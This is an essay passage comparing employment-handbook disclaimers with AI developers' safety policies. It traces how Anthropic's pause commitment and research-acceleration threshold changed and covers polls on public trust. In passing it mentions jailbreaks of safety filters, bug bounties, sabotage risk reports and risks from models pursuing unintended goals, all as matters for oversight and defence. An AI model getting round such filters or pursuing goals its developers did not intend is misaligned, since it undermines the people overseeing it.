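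Two Wyoming Supreme Court decisions show how much can depend on the reader. In *McDonald v. Mobil Coal Producing* (1991), a coal company had put its disclaimer in the handbook's welcome message, in ordinary type. The same message stated that the company intended to continue its policies and urged employees to keep the handbook for reference. McDonald had also signed a job application stating that employment was at will. The court still held that a jury should decide whether the handbook had changed his status, because clarity was essential "for persons untutored in contract law". It added that the company's private intentions were irrelevant if its conduct had given McDonald good reason to rely on the handbook.

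Ten years later, in *Hoff v. City of Casper-Natrona County Health Department*, the same court ruled against a division director. The at-will language in his employer's manual was inconspicuous, but Hoff had signed a separate form acknowledging that the manual was not a contract. He had also chaired the committee that proposed the manual. The court relied on the signed form as evidence of the employer's intent, and Pedersen places the case among those that focus on the employer. But Hoff had far more reason than McDonald to know what the manual meant, so both results are consistent with the objective test.

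Pedersen chose her twelve cases for their opposite outcomes, so they can show that courts use both approaches, but not how often. A court's stated approach may not have caused its decision, since judges who already favor one side can emphasize the evidence that supports it. The victories for employees were also limited. In *Dillon* and *McDonald*, the courts held only that the employer was not entitled to win without a trial.

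### A disclaimer as one term among several

In *Defusing Disclaimers*, Arnow-Richman and Verkerke (2026) argue that courts defer too readily to disclaimers and that contract law doesn't require them to. Verkerke had read his 1995 survey of employers as support for the at-will rule, but he and Arnow-Richman object that employers use disclaimers to escape their own commitments while preserving terms they want to enforce against workers, such as arbitration agreements and restrictions on working for competitors. The most careful disclaimers also deny legal force to supervisors' promises.

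Arnow-Richman and Verkerke propose treating a disclaimer as "just one source of governing terms", which courts should reconcile with the employer's other commitments and sometimes subordinate to them. They draw on three parts of general contract law. Scholars have long questioned whether consumers really agree to standard terms they had no part in writing. Courts often interpret unclear terms against the side that drafted them and in line with the weaker side's reasonable expectations. And doctrines such as good faith modestly limit what a drafter can impose. Arnow-Richman and Verkerke think these ideas suit employment especially well because the parties never put all their obligations into one final document.

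Suppose a handbook contains a clear at-will disclaimer but also promises two written warnings before any dismissal for poor work. The company has always given these warnings, and a supervisor tells a new employee that she can count on them. If the company dismissed her for poor work without the warnings and she sued, most courts would reject her claim because of the disclaimer. A court following Arnow-Richman and Verkerke could instead give effect to both terms. The company could still dismiss people for any lawful reason, but it would have to give the warnings before dismissing someone for poor work.

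This approach would help the workers in Kim's vignette less, because their employer's only statement was a disclaimer. With no conflicting promise to weigh against it, a court would probably still find the dismissal lawful. *Employment Law Reform from a Contracts Perspective* (Arnow-Richman, 2025) proposes changing the employment terms themselves. The proposal would keep many features of at-will employment but give workers an initial period of protected employment and reasonable notice of dismissal, and would limit employers' ability to remove these rights with a standard disclaimer.

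### What surveys can and cannot prove about reasonableness

A survey can show that a belief is common, but not that it is justified. Estlund makes this point with an example from accident law, which requires people to take reasonable care for the safety of others. Evidence that most people neglect this duty when it suits them would be no reason to lower the standard. Similarly, even if most employees threw their handbooks away unread, an employee who did so might still have reason to know what hers contained.

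However, Estlund thinks common beliefs deserve more weight in contracts where one side knows much more than the other and regularly benefits from the other's ignorance. Surveys can also affect what the better-informed side has reason to know. An employer familiar with Kim's research has reason to expect that its workers may disregard a one-sentence disclaimer. This makes it harder for the employer to argue that the sentence was enough to inform them, though it doesn't turn their belief into a promise by the employer. Consumer-deception law and securities law have their own tests for statements made to large audiences.

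A court applying the objective test would also want to know what employees thought the employer had said. Kim's disclaimer question can't show this, because it didn't separate workers who misread the clause from those who misjudged the law.

Courts have sometimes changed the law to match what people expected, and Estlund offers housing as a precedent. Under the old common law, tenants took a property as they found it, and landlords had no general duty to maintain it. In *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held that city tenants could legitimately expect heat, working plumbing and proper maintenance, even if the lease said otherwise. The court relied on its own sense of what tenants expected, without citing evidence of what they actually believed. It also relied on tenants' need for housing, the housing shortage, landlords' greater bargaining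 power and the effects of bad housing on everyone else.

Estlund sees a similar case for protecting workers from unfair dismissal, with better evidence of what people believe than the *Javins* court had. She also recognizes that employers may need more flexibility than landlords, and that unfair dismissals threaten public health and safety less directly than unsafe housing does. Kim's surveys could show a court what workers expect, but the court would still need policy reasons to make those expectations binding.

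## What AI safety policies promise, and how developers have kept them

Readers of an AI safety policy have to weigh its promises together with its reservations, as some courts do with employee handbooks. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 8, as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a second version, dated April 15, 2025. The company has since added a separate framework for legal compliance, but OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on April 17.

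Each company identifies levels of capability, called thresholds, that could make a model dangerous, and plans stronger safeguards for models that reach them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

### How the policies hedge

The broadest hedge in these policies is the developer's right to revise them. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" that it will "continually update", and Google DeepMind plans similar updates in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Because even the firmest commitment can be revised, it matters how much warning readers get. Most states require an employer to give reasonable notice before it revokes a handbook promise. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Google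 DeepMind issued press releases for its earlier versions but not for version 3.1, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Discretionary verbs are common too. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a set of protocols that "aims to address" severe risks. When it announced version 2, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that if it found a material risk to the public that its safeguards had not reduced, "we aim to share information" with the relevant officials when doing so would help to make AI safer. The company would judge whether the risk was material, which officials were relevant and whether telling them would help, and even then it had promised only to aim to tell them. In the 1994 experiment by Schmedemann and McLean Parks, the strength of a promise's verb was among the largest influences on readers, so people who read DeepMind's statement closely may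 well notice how little it promises.

Some commitments depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news article, reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to change its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic has two conditional commitments to delay development and deployment. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their safeguards.

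If several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, neither commitment applies. Anthropic also warns that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold, and a member of the public would have even less.

Other hedges come from standards that a developer leaves undefined. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the current version has stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state what level of assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic's equivalent standard is a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic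 concedes that developers may differ greatly over what good risk assessment looks like.

Finally, in some passages developers deny that the text is binding at all. Anthropic calls its whole policy voluntary. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry, including much stronger security than it promises for itself, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

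### What remains firm

Anthropic's firmest commitments are about procedure. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report assessing the dangers from its models, and it will disclose every redaction in the public version. It will share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. It also won't impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. These commitments use "will" and describe acts that someone could check, although Anthropic could still revise them.

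Anthropic's one substantial commitment about safeguards is to maintain or improve its present protections, known as ASL-3, for the weapons threshold described above. These include automated filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass those filters, and security controls. Anthropic "expects" these protections to keep the risk low enough to meet its own recommended standard, but does not guarantee that they will.

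Anthropic commits to either keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later report. This is less firm than it sounds, because Anthropic could drop a safeguard, disclose the change, and still comply with this part of the commitment. However, Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

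Promises to disclose are useful to outsiders, but they don't limit risk directly. Anthropic could keep all its procedural promises and still release a model it considered dangerous, as long as it explained why in a report. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve the report if the explanation relied heavily on the argument that competitors' models were already creating similar risks.

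### Comparison with an at-will clause

Kim's respondents read that an employer could dismiss people "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's policy is its statement that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Both sentences are short and use ordinary words, but the first states what the company may do, and "without cause" identifies the protection the worker lacks. To understand Anthropic's sentence, a reader has to look up the recommendations in a table several pages long, then work out that the company may train or release a model without meeting them.

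A version as plain as Kim's might be "Anthropic may release a model whether or not it meets these recommendations", followed by the two situations in which it has promised to delay. The existing statement is at least prominent, since Anthropic puts it in the introduction and repeats the point in the next section. Another reservation in the policy is closer to an at-will clause in its directness. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

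### How Anthropic's commitment to pause changed

In Schmedemann's 2003 experiment, people were more likely to find a breach of contract when the company had usually kept its promise to others. Readers of an AI safety policy may likewise consider the developer's record as well as the policy's wording. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and its revisions are the easiest to trace.

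The best-known commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was to pause developing and deploying a model if it was about to reach a capability level before the safeguards for that level were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how this commitment and its exceptions changed.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exceptions and reservations |
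|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the next capability level | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | Another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if it had a clear lead, or if its leading competitors had strong safeguards | No commitment to pause in any other situation |
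| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit |

The exception became much broader between the first and second versions. In the first, it would have applied only if the other developer was so reckless that a catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In the second, a competitor with weaker safeguards could be enough to trigger it. Anthropic said it would in that case invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

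Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, while the opening sentence of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A court deciding whether a handbook disclaimer was conspicuous would have noticed that difference in placement, as the Alaska court did with one sentence in an 85-page manual.

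Many readers apparently took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them. They offer no survey, so we don't know how common this belief was. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, agrees with them in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Still, he accepts that readers could easily take the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and adds that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

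Williams and Freund note that some people think the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Anthropic ended the promise by using its general power to revise rather than by invoking the exception, so even someone who had read the footnote carefully could have been surprised. In that respect the episode resembles a handbook revision more than a dismissal in breach of the handbook, since Anthropic withdrew the promise before it would have had to keep it.

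### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's official explanation is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Karnofsky's reasons partly concern feasibility. The next levels of safeguards would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Its leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the capabilities requiring those safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. He cites the RAND Corporation's judgment that its highest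 security level isn't currently achievable.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer might spend a long time in this "grey zone", and Karnofsky fears that a unilateral pause then would look like "crying wolf".

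Karnofsky also argues that a firm promise can put pressure on a company's own risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

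The argument is plausible, but an outside body could decide whether a company has crossed a threshold, so dropping the commitment isn't the only option. The pressure arose because the company made that decision itself and would face the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic writes that third-party governance is probably the best way to apply its recommendations, although Karnofsky considers sufficient regulation unlikely in the current political environment.

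Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn far more attention than publishing a report that admits a high risk. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They later viewed the change more favorably because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and they preferred honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

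Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay.

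The pause is evidence that a developer won't always release a model just because it has reserved the power to. It doesn't restore the old commitment, which also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely. Under the policy, Anthropic is as free to resume releases as it was to suspend them, unless one of the conditions about competitors applies. Someone who now expects Anthropic to pause whenever risks rise would be relying on its conduct, as Hoffmann-La Roche's employees could rely on their employer's, but one pause is much weaker evidence than years of honoring a manual.

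### A threshold that kept moving

If a commitment depends on a threshold, the developer can also change the commitment by redefining the threshold. Anthropic has several times changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and each change affected when further safeguards or reviews would be needed.

At the start of 2026, a model would cross Anthropic's next threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend and explaining how the company had reduced those risks. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on judgments more subjective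 than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer committed to making an affirmative case. It still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at that point, and its Risk Reports may include some of the same material. Version 3.1 clarified that progress itself had to double, not just researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

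That difficulty is real, since nobody has measured this before. But the February change came just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the old threshold, and it removed a duty that might soon have applied. A reader can't tell from the dates alone whether the company was correcting a badly designed test or avoiding its consequences. Karnofsky had been advocating the wider rewrite for about a year, which makes the first explanation more plausible, though he also wanted to avoid the consequences because he thought they were unreasonable.

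The evaluator METR has independently reviewed how Anthropic applied the new threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR received a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

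The disagreement was narrow. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

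METR's review is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own assessment, but it is a limited check on compliance. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, although METR could disclose any removals. METR also assessed only the reasoning in one section, not Anthropic's overall compliance with the policy. In Anthropic's favor, it gave METR this access before its policy required an outside review. That requirement applies when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, and Anthropic had not yet concluded that any model had.

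According to Zinner, Anthropic declared in a November 10 amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed acceleration.

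It is unclear what Anthropic now has to do. Several duties, including outside review and the conditional commitments to delay, depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this same threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of models it hasn't built, it isn't obvious that any existing model is "highly capable". Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Outsiders can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted forecasts about future models.

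### Other promises, kept and missed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April it had met two Roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal study of how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Amodei had also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and he reports that the company has begun working with them.

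Anthropic also set a goal of becoming as good at finding jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, as all the participants in its bug-bounty program combined. The program pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. The target date was January 1, 2027, and at the outset Anthropic expressed only moderate confidence in reaching the goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6, 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties it ran against its biological-weapons filters between April and September.

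These successes show that a goal can influence a company even after the company has called it non-binding. Karnofsky similarly believes that the older policy made Anthropic's filters more resistant to jailbreaks than they otherwise would have been, because a publicly declared goal gave many busy teams a reason to cooperate. He is an insider, though, and there is no comparison company to test his judgment against. Anthropic also chose the Roadmap goals and decided when it had met them, which Williams and Freund compare to "grading its own homework".

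Anthropic has admitted some failures. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the requirements:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed a set of tests for autonomous behavior without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required.
- Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have underestimated what it could do.
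- In one area, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing the requirements. It extended the deadline to six months and replaced the required margin with a more general estimate. It argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but some of the rules it later complied with were easier than the original ones.

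A change in May 2025 raises a similar question about security. Anthropic amended its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections the same month. It said it made the change because the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to follow from a jailbreak than from a theft. Karnofsky's account suggests that practicality also mattered. Readers had disagreed about what the standard meant before the change. Some believed it was meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access, which he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available, while others understood it to require much less.

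OpenAI similarly narrowed the scope of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It dropped persuasion as a risk category, saying that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the previous version had described a critical level of persuasion as enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest.

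OpenAI has also been quick to disclose a result that could hurt the company. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments.

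## The public as reader: fine print and trust in AI developers

No one seems to have published a study in which members of the public read an AI safety policy and explained what it commits the developer to do. Any claim that the public makes a mistake similar to the one workers made in Kim's survey therefore has to rest on research into related questions.

Two projects come fairly close to asking whether people think an AI company must keep its safety commitments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people how far testing an AI system can eliminate its flaws, keep hackers out or prevent harmful use. The answers could show whether people expect too much of safety tests, but not whether they think a company has to run the tests or act on the results. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* describes British focus groups with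 35 people, who each attended two sessions a week apart. Participants had a general understanding of assurance (ways of checking that a system can be trusted) but didn't always know how it applies to AI. They were more familiar with checks on safety and security than with other kinds. The sessions covered how to describe such checks, not whether a company may drop them.

### Polls on trust and regulation

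Americans have little trust in AI companies. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. The answers in August 2024 were almost identical.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, found that 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. This looks worse than Pew's result, but the polls asked about different things, so they can't show that trust fell between February and September. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, also from September, nearly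 three in four Americans thought technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm from AI.

No poll seems to have asked Americans directly whether they think the government already regulates AI developers. The Center Square reports a June poll of 2,585 registered voters in which 45% said there was "too little" government regulation of AI, 23% said the amount was about right, and 13% said there was too much. Someone who thinks no rules exist and someone who thinks weak rules exist could both answer "too little".

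Melbourne Business School reports that 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI, but 30% believed that current laws, regulation and safeguards were adequate to make AI use safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them thought the protections were adequate but knew of no rule that provided them. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since some may have been thinking of general consumer law or companies' own safeguards. Still, it is the poll result closest to Kim's finding. The Australian results come from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Across all the countries, 43% thought current regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

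Americans don't seem to feel well protected by their government. In the Pew Research Center survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But a person can believe that a law exists and still expect it to fail, as Estlund suggested some of Kim's workers did.

### Why trust doesn't show that anyone has read a policy

A person can distrust AI companies without having read any of their safety policies, simply because of news about job losses, an annoying chatbot or a long-standing dislike of social media companies. That distrust may still be well founded. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their public conduct, and on average they earned 52% of the available points. But people who answered "none at all" to Quinnipiac probably hadn't checked the companies' conduct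 in this way.

Many people say they don't know enough to judge. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or the model's developer, Anthropic (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Of these, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight also asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 43% thought these were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 33% didn't know enough to say.

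Reliance goes further, because it means acting on a statement. A customer might choose one chatbot over another because its developer has promised not to release dangerous models, or a voter might stop asking for legislation because companies seem to be managing the risks. None of these polls included a question about whether anyone had acted in this way.

Voters prefer legal requirements when pollsters offer them a choice. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, but it paired most of its proposals with the strongest objection to them, which makes the results harder to dismiss. The results suggest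 that few people would knowingly settle for a voluntary policy. But respondents learned from the question that review might be voluntary, so the survey can't show how many had assumed it was compulsory. Tung and Sonn's survey on just-cause laws had the same limitation.

### How people treat terms they haven't read

Research on consumer contracts is more useful here, because it deals with people who know a document exists but haven't read it. Wilkinson-Ryan (2015), in *Intuitive Formalism in Contract*, cites research indicating that about one online shopper in a thousand reads the standard terms. She thinks the main obstacle is attention. A company can rewrite a contract for someone with a junior high school education, but nobody has time to read the terms for every purchase they make, file they download and building they enter.

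Ordinary people are probably even less likely to read an AI safety policy. A shopper has to click past the terms to complete a purchase, but someone can use a chatbot without ever seeing the developer's safety policy. Most people who know anything about such a policy presumably learned it from a news story or the company's public statements. They may have heard the commitment without the hedges, unlike Kim's respondents, who had the disclaimer in front of them.

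Contract law generally holds people to terms they could have read but didn't, and most laypeople seem to agree with this. Wilkinson-Ryan describes an earlier experiment about a consumer who discovers that his credit card contract includes a fee for paying online. Some participants read that the contract was two pages long, others that it was fifteen. The fifteen-page group overwhelmingly thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to read the contract, but they blamed the consumer just as much as the two-page group did. More than 80% of each group agreed that he was to blame.

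### When people think a contract exists

In *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) asked 100 people recruited online to identify when American law would find a binding contract. They paid an extra 25 cents for each correct answer, to encourage people to report what they thought the law was. In one story, Pam advertises her car on Facebook for $2,000. Doug emails that he will buy it at that price, and Pam replies, "Yes! I'll see you tomorrow." The story specified that emails could form a contract, and legally one exists once Pam has replied. Only 24% chose that moment, while 18% chose Doug's email and 51% thought there was no contract until he paid.

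In another story, a building contractor leaves a written offer with a homeowner and tells him to accept by calling the office. The homeowner signs the paperwork alone that night and calls the next morning. A third of respondents correctly said that the call formed the contract, but most said the signature did, although the contractor couldn't have known about it. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman conclude that laypeople think people form a contract by completing formalities, above all signing, whereas under the law it depends mainly on whether the two sides have communicated their agreement.

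People also behave differently when they believe they are under contract. In a separate experiment, 296 people imagined buying car insurance for $77 a month. Everyone was covered immediately and could cancel without penalty for three days. The only difference was that half read that their contract had already begun, while the rest read that it would begin after the three days. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who thought they were under contract said they were less likely to ask a competitor for a quote (4.2 against 5.1) and less likely to switch to save $7 a month (3.9 against 4.5).

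Wilkinson-Ryan found a similar effect for signatures. Participants imagined that they had agreed to sell a boat for $12,000 and then received an offer of $12,500. State law gave both sides three days to withdraw. When the buyer and seller had signed an agreement, 30.3% of participants would cancel to take the better offer, compared with 44.0% when they had only agreed verbally. But the two groups rated cancelling as similarly wrong, so the signature doesn't seem to have worked by making cancellation look more immoral.

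People also feel some obligation before any contract exists. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman asked people to imagine buying a used car from a dealer and then finding a similar one elsewhere for $14,750. Each person read about one stage of the purchase, and in all but the earliest stage, they had already offered $15,000. In every version, a buyer could return the car for a full refund within three days of signing.

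| How far the purchase had gone | Would, or might, buy the other car | How wrong that would be (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer had left a voicemail | 88.3% | 1.5 |
| Buyer had offered $15,000 | 80.8% | 2.0 |
| Dealer had accepted | 60.8% | 2.1 |
| Buyer had signed and paid | 42.8% | 2.9 |

Willingness to cancel fell sharply when the dealer accepted, and fell again after the buyer had signed and paid. If only the legal contract mattered, it would have fallen just once, at acceptance. In a related experiment with 101 people, 84.3% said they would abandon a private seller to save $300 if he had cleaned his car before advertising it, compared with 70.0% if he had cleaned it and taken down his "For Sale" sign because of their call. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but there was a significant effect on a second measure, the price at which people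 would switch. People apparently feel more bound when someone else has relied on them.

Respondents were paid about a dollar to answer online survey questions about imaginary situations, and Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman warn that they may have made themselves look more honorable than they are. The experiments also measured what people feel they owe a seller, and people may have different standards for what a large company owes them.

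### Fine print that the law wouldn't enforce

The belief that signing settles the matter can lead consumers to give up rights they still have. In a 1997 study by Dennis Stolle and Andrew Slain, which Wilkinson-Ryan describes, participants imagined being injured at a health club. Half had a contract that released the club from liability for injuries, including those caused by its own negligence. These participants were less likely to say they would consult a lawyer or ask the club for compensation, even though they rated the contract no less fair than the other half did.

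Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers examined a more extreme case in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020). Their four studies described sellers who lied about a product or service to make a sale. The written contract contradicted the lie, and the buyer signed without reading it. American law often gives such a buyer a remedy, because a company can't necessarily escape responsibility for a lie by printing the truth in the contract. Laypeople nevertheless tended to think the buyer had consented and a court would enforce the contract as written. Respondents with legal training were more likely to see that the deception mattered. The fine print also made laypeople less inclined to sue, complain or warn others about the company.

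The workers in Kim's study made nearly the opposite mistake. Most of them thought the law protected them even after reading a disclaimer, while these consumers thought the fine print had removed protection that the law still gave them.

One possible explanation is that people infer the law from what they usually see. Wilkinson-Ryan argues that consumers learn about contracts from phone companies, banks and online shops, whose standard terms courts nearly always enforce. Kim and Estlund suggest that workers may likewise mistake employers' usual practice for a legal rule. Both groups would then be generalizing from experience, with opposite results.

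The kind of document may also matter. Consumers in these experiments had signed a contract, while Kim's disclaimer was a sentence in a personnel manual. A worker might think that she can give up a right by signing, but that her employer can't take it away just by printing a disclaimer in its own manual. An experiment could test this by showing some people Kim's sentence in a manual and others the same sentence above the employee's signature.

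The two sets of results also conflict less than they appear to, because several of the consumer studies asked about blame or willingness to complain, while Kim asked only whether the dismissal was lawful. Her respondents might have agreed that an employee should have read the manual and still thought it was illegal to fire him to save money.

### A citizen who has signed nothing

Someone who hears about an AI safety policy hasn't signed it, clicked to accept it or paid for anything under it. About half of Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman's respondents saw no contract between two people who had agreed on a sale by email, so few people would probably see one in a document that a company has posted on its website. Because people associate contracts with formalities such as signing, they should be less likely to think that a court would hold the developer to its promises. They also have no particular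 reason to accept the developer's reservations, since consumers seem to accept fine print because they think they have agreed to it.

Kim's workers are therefore the better guide to how a citizen might go wrong, because both would be mistaken about the general law rather than about an agreement. The closest equivalent to the workers' belief would be assuming that the government must approve a powerful AI model before its release, as it does a new drug. A person who assumed this might pay little attention to a company's right to revise its policy, because the policy wouldn't seem to be the main protection.

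But the polls don't suggest this belief is nearly as common as the one Kim found. Many voters think AI is regulated too little, and Americans have little confidence in either the companies or the government. Workers also have years of experience that seems to confirm their belief, while most citizens have no comparable experience of how AI developers decide whether to release a model.

Citizens might instead rely on a developer's sense of obligation or its fear of embarrassment, which they could do without misunderstanding the law. A person who expects Anthropic to keep a published commitment because breaking it would cause a scandal has a reason for her belief, though that reason is weaker now that Anthropic has withdrawn its commitment to pause.

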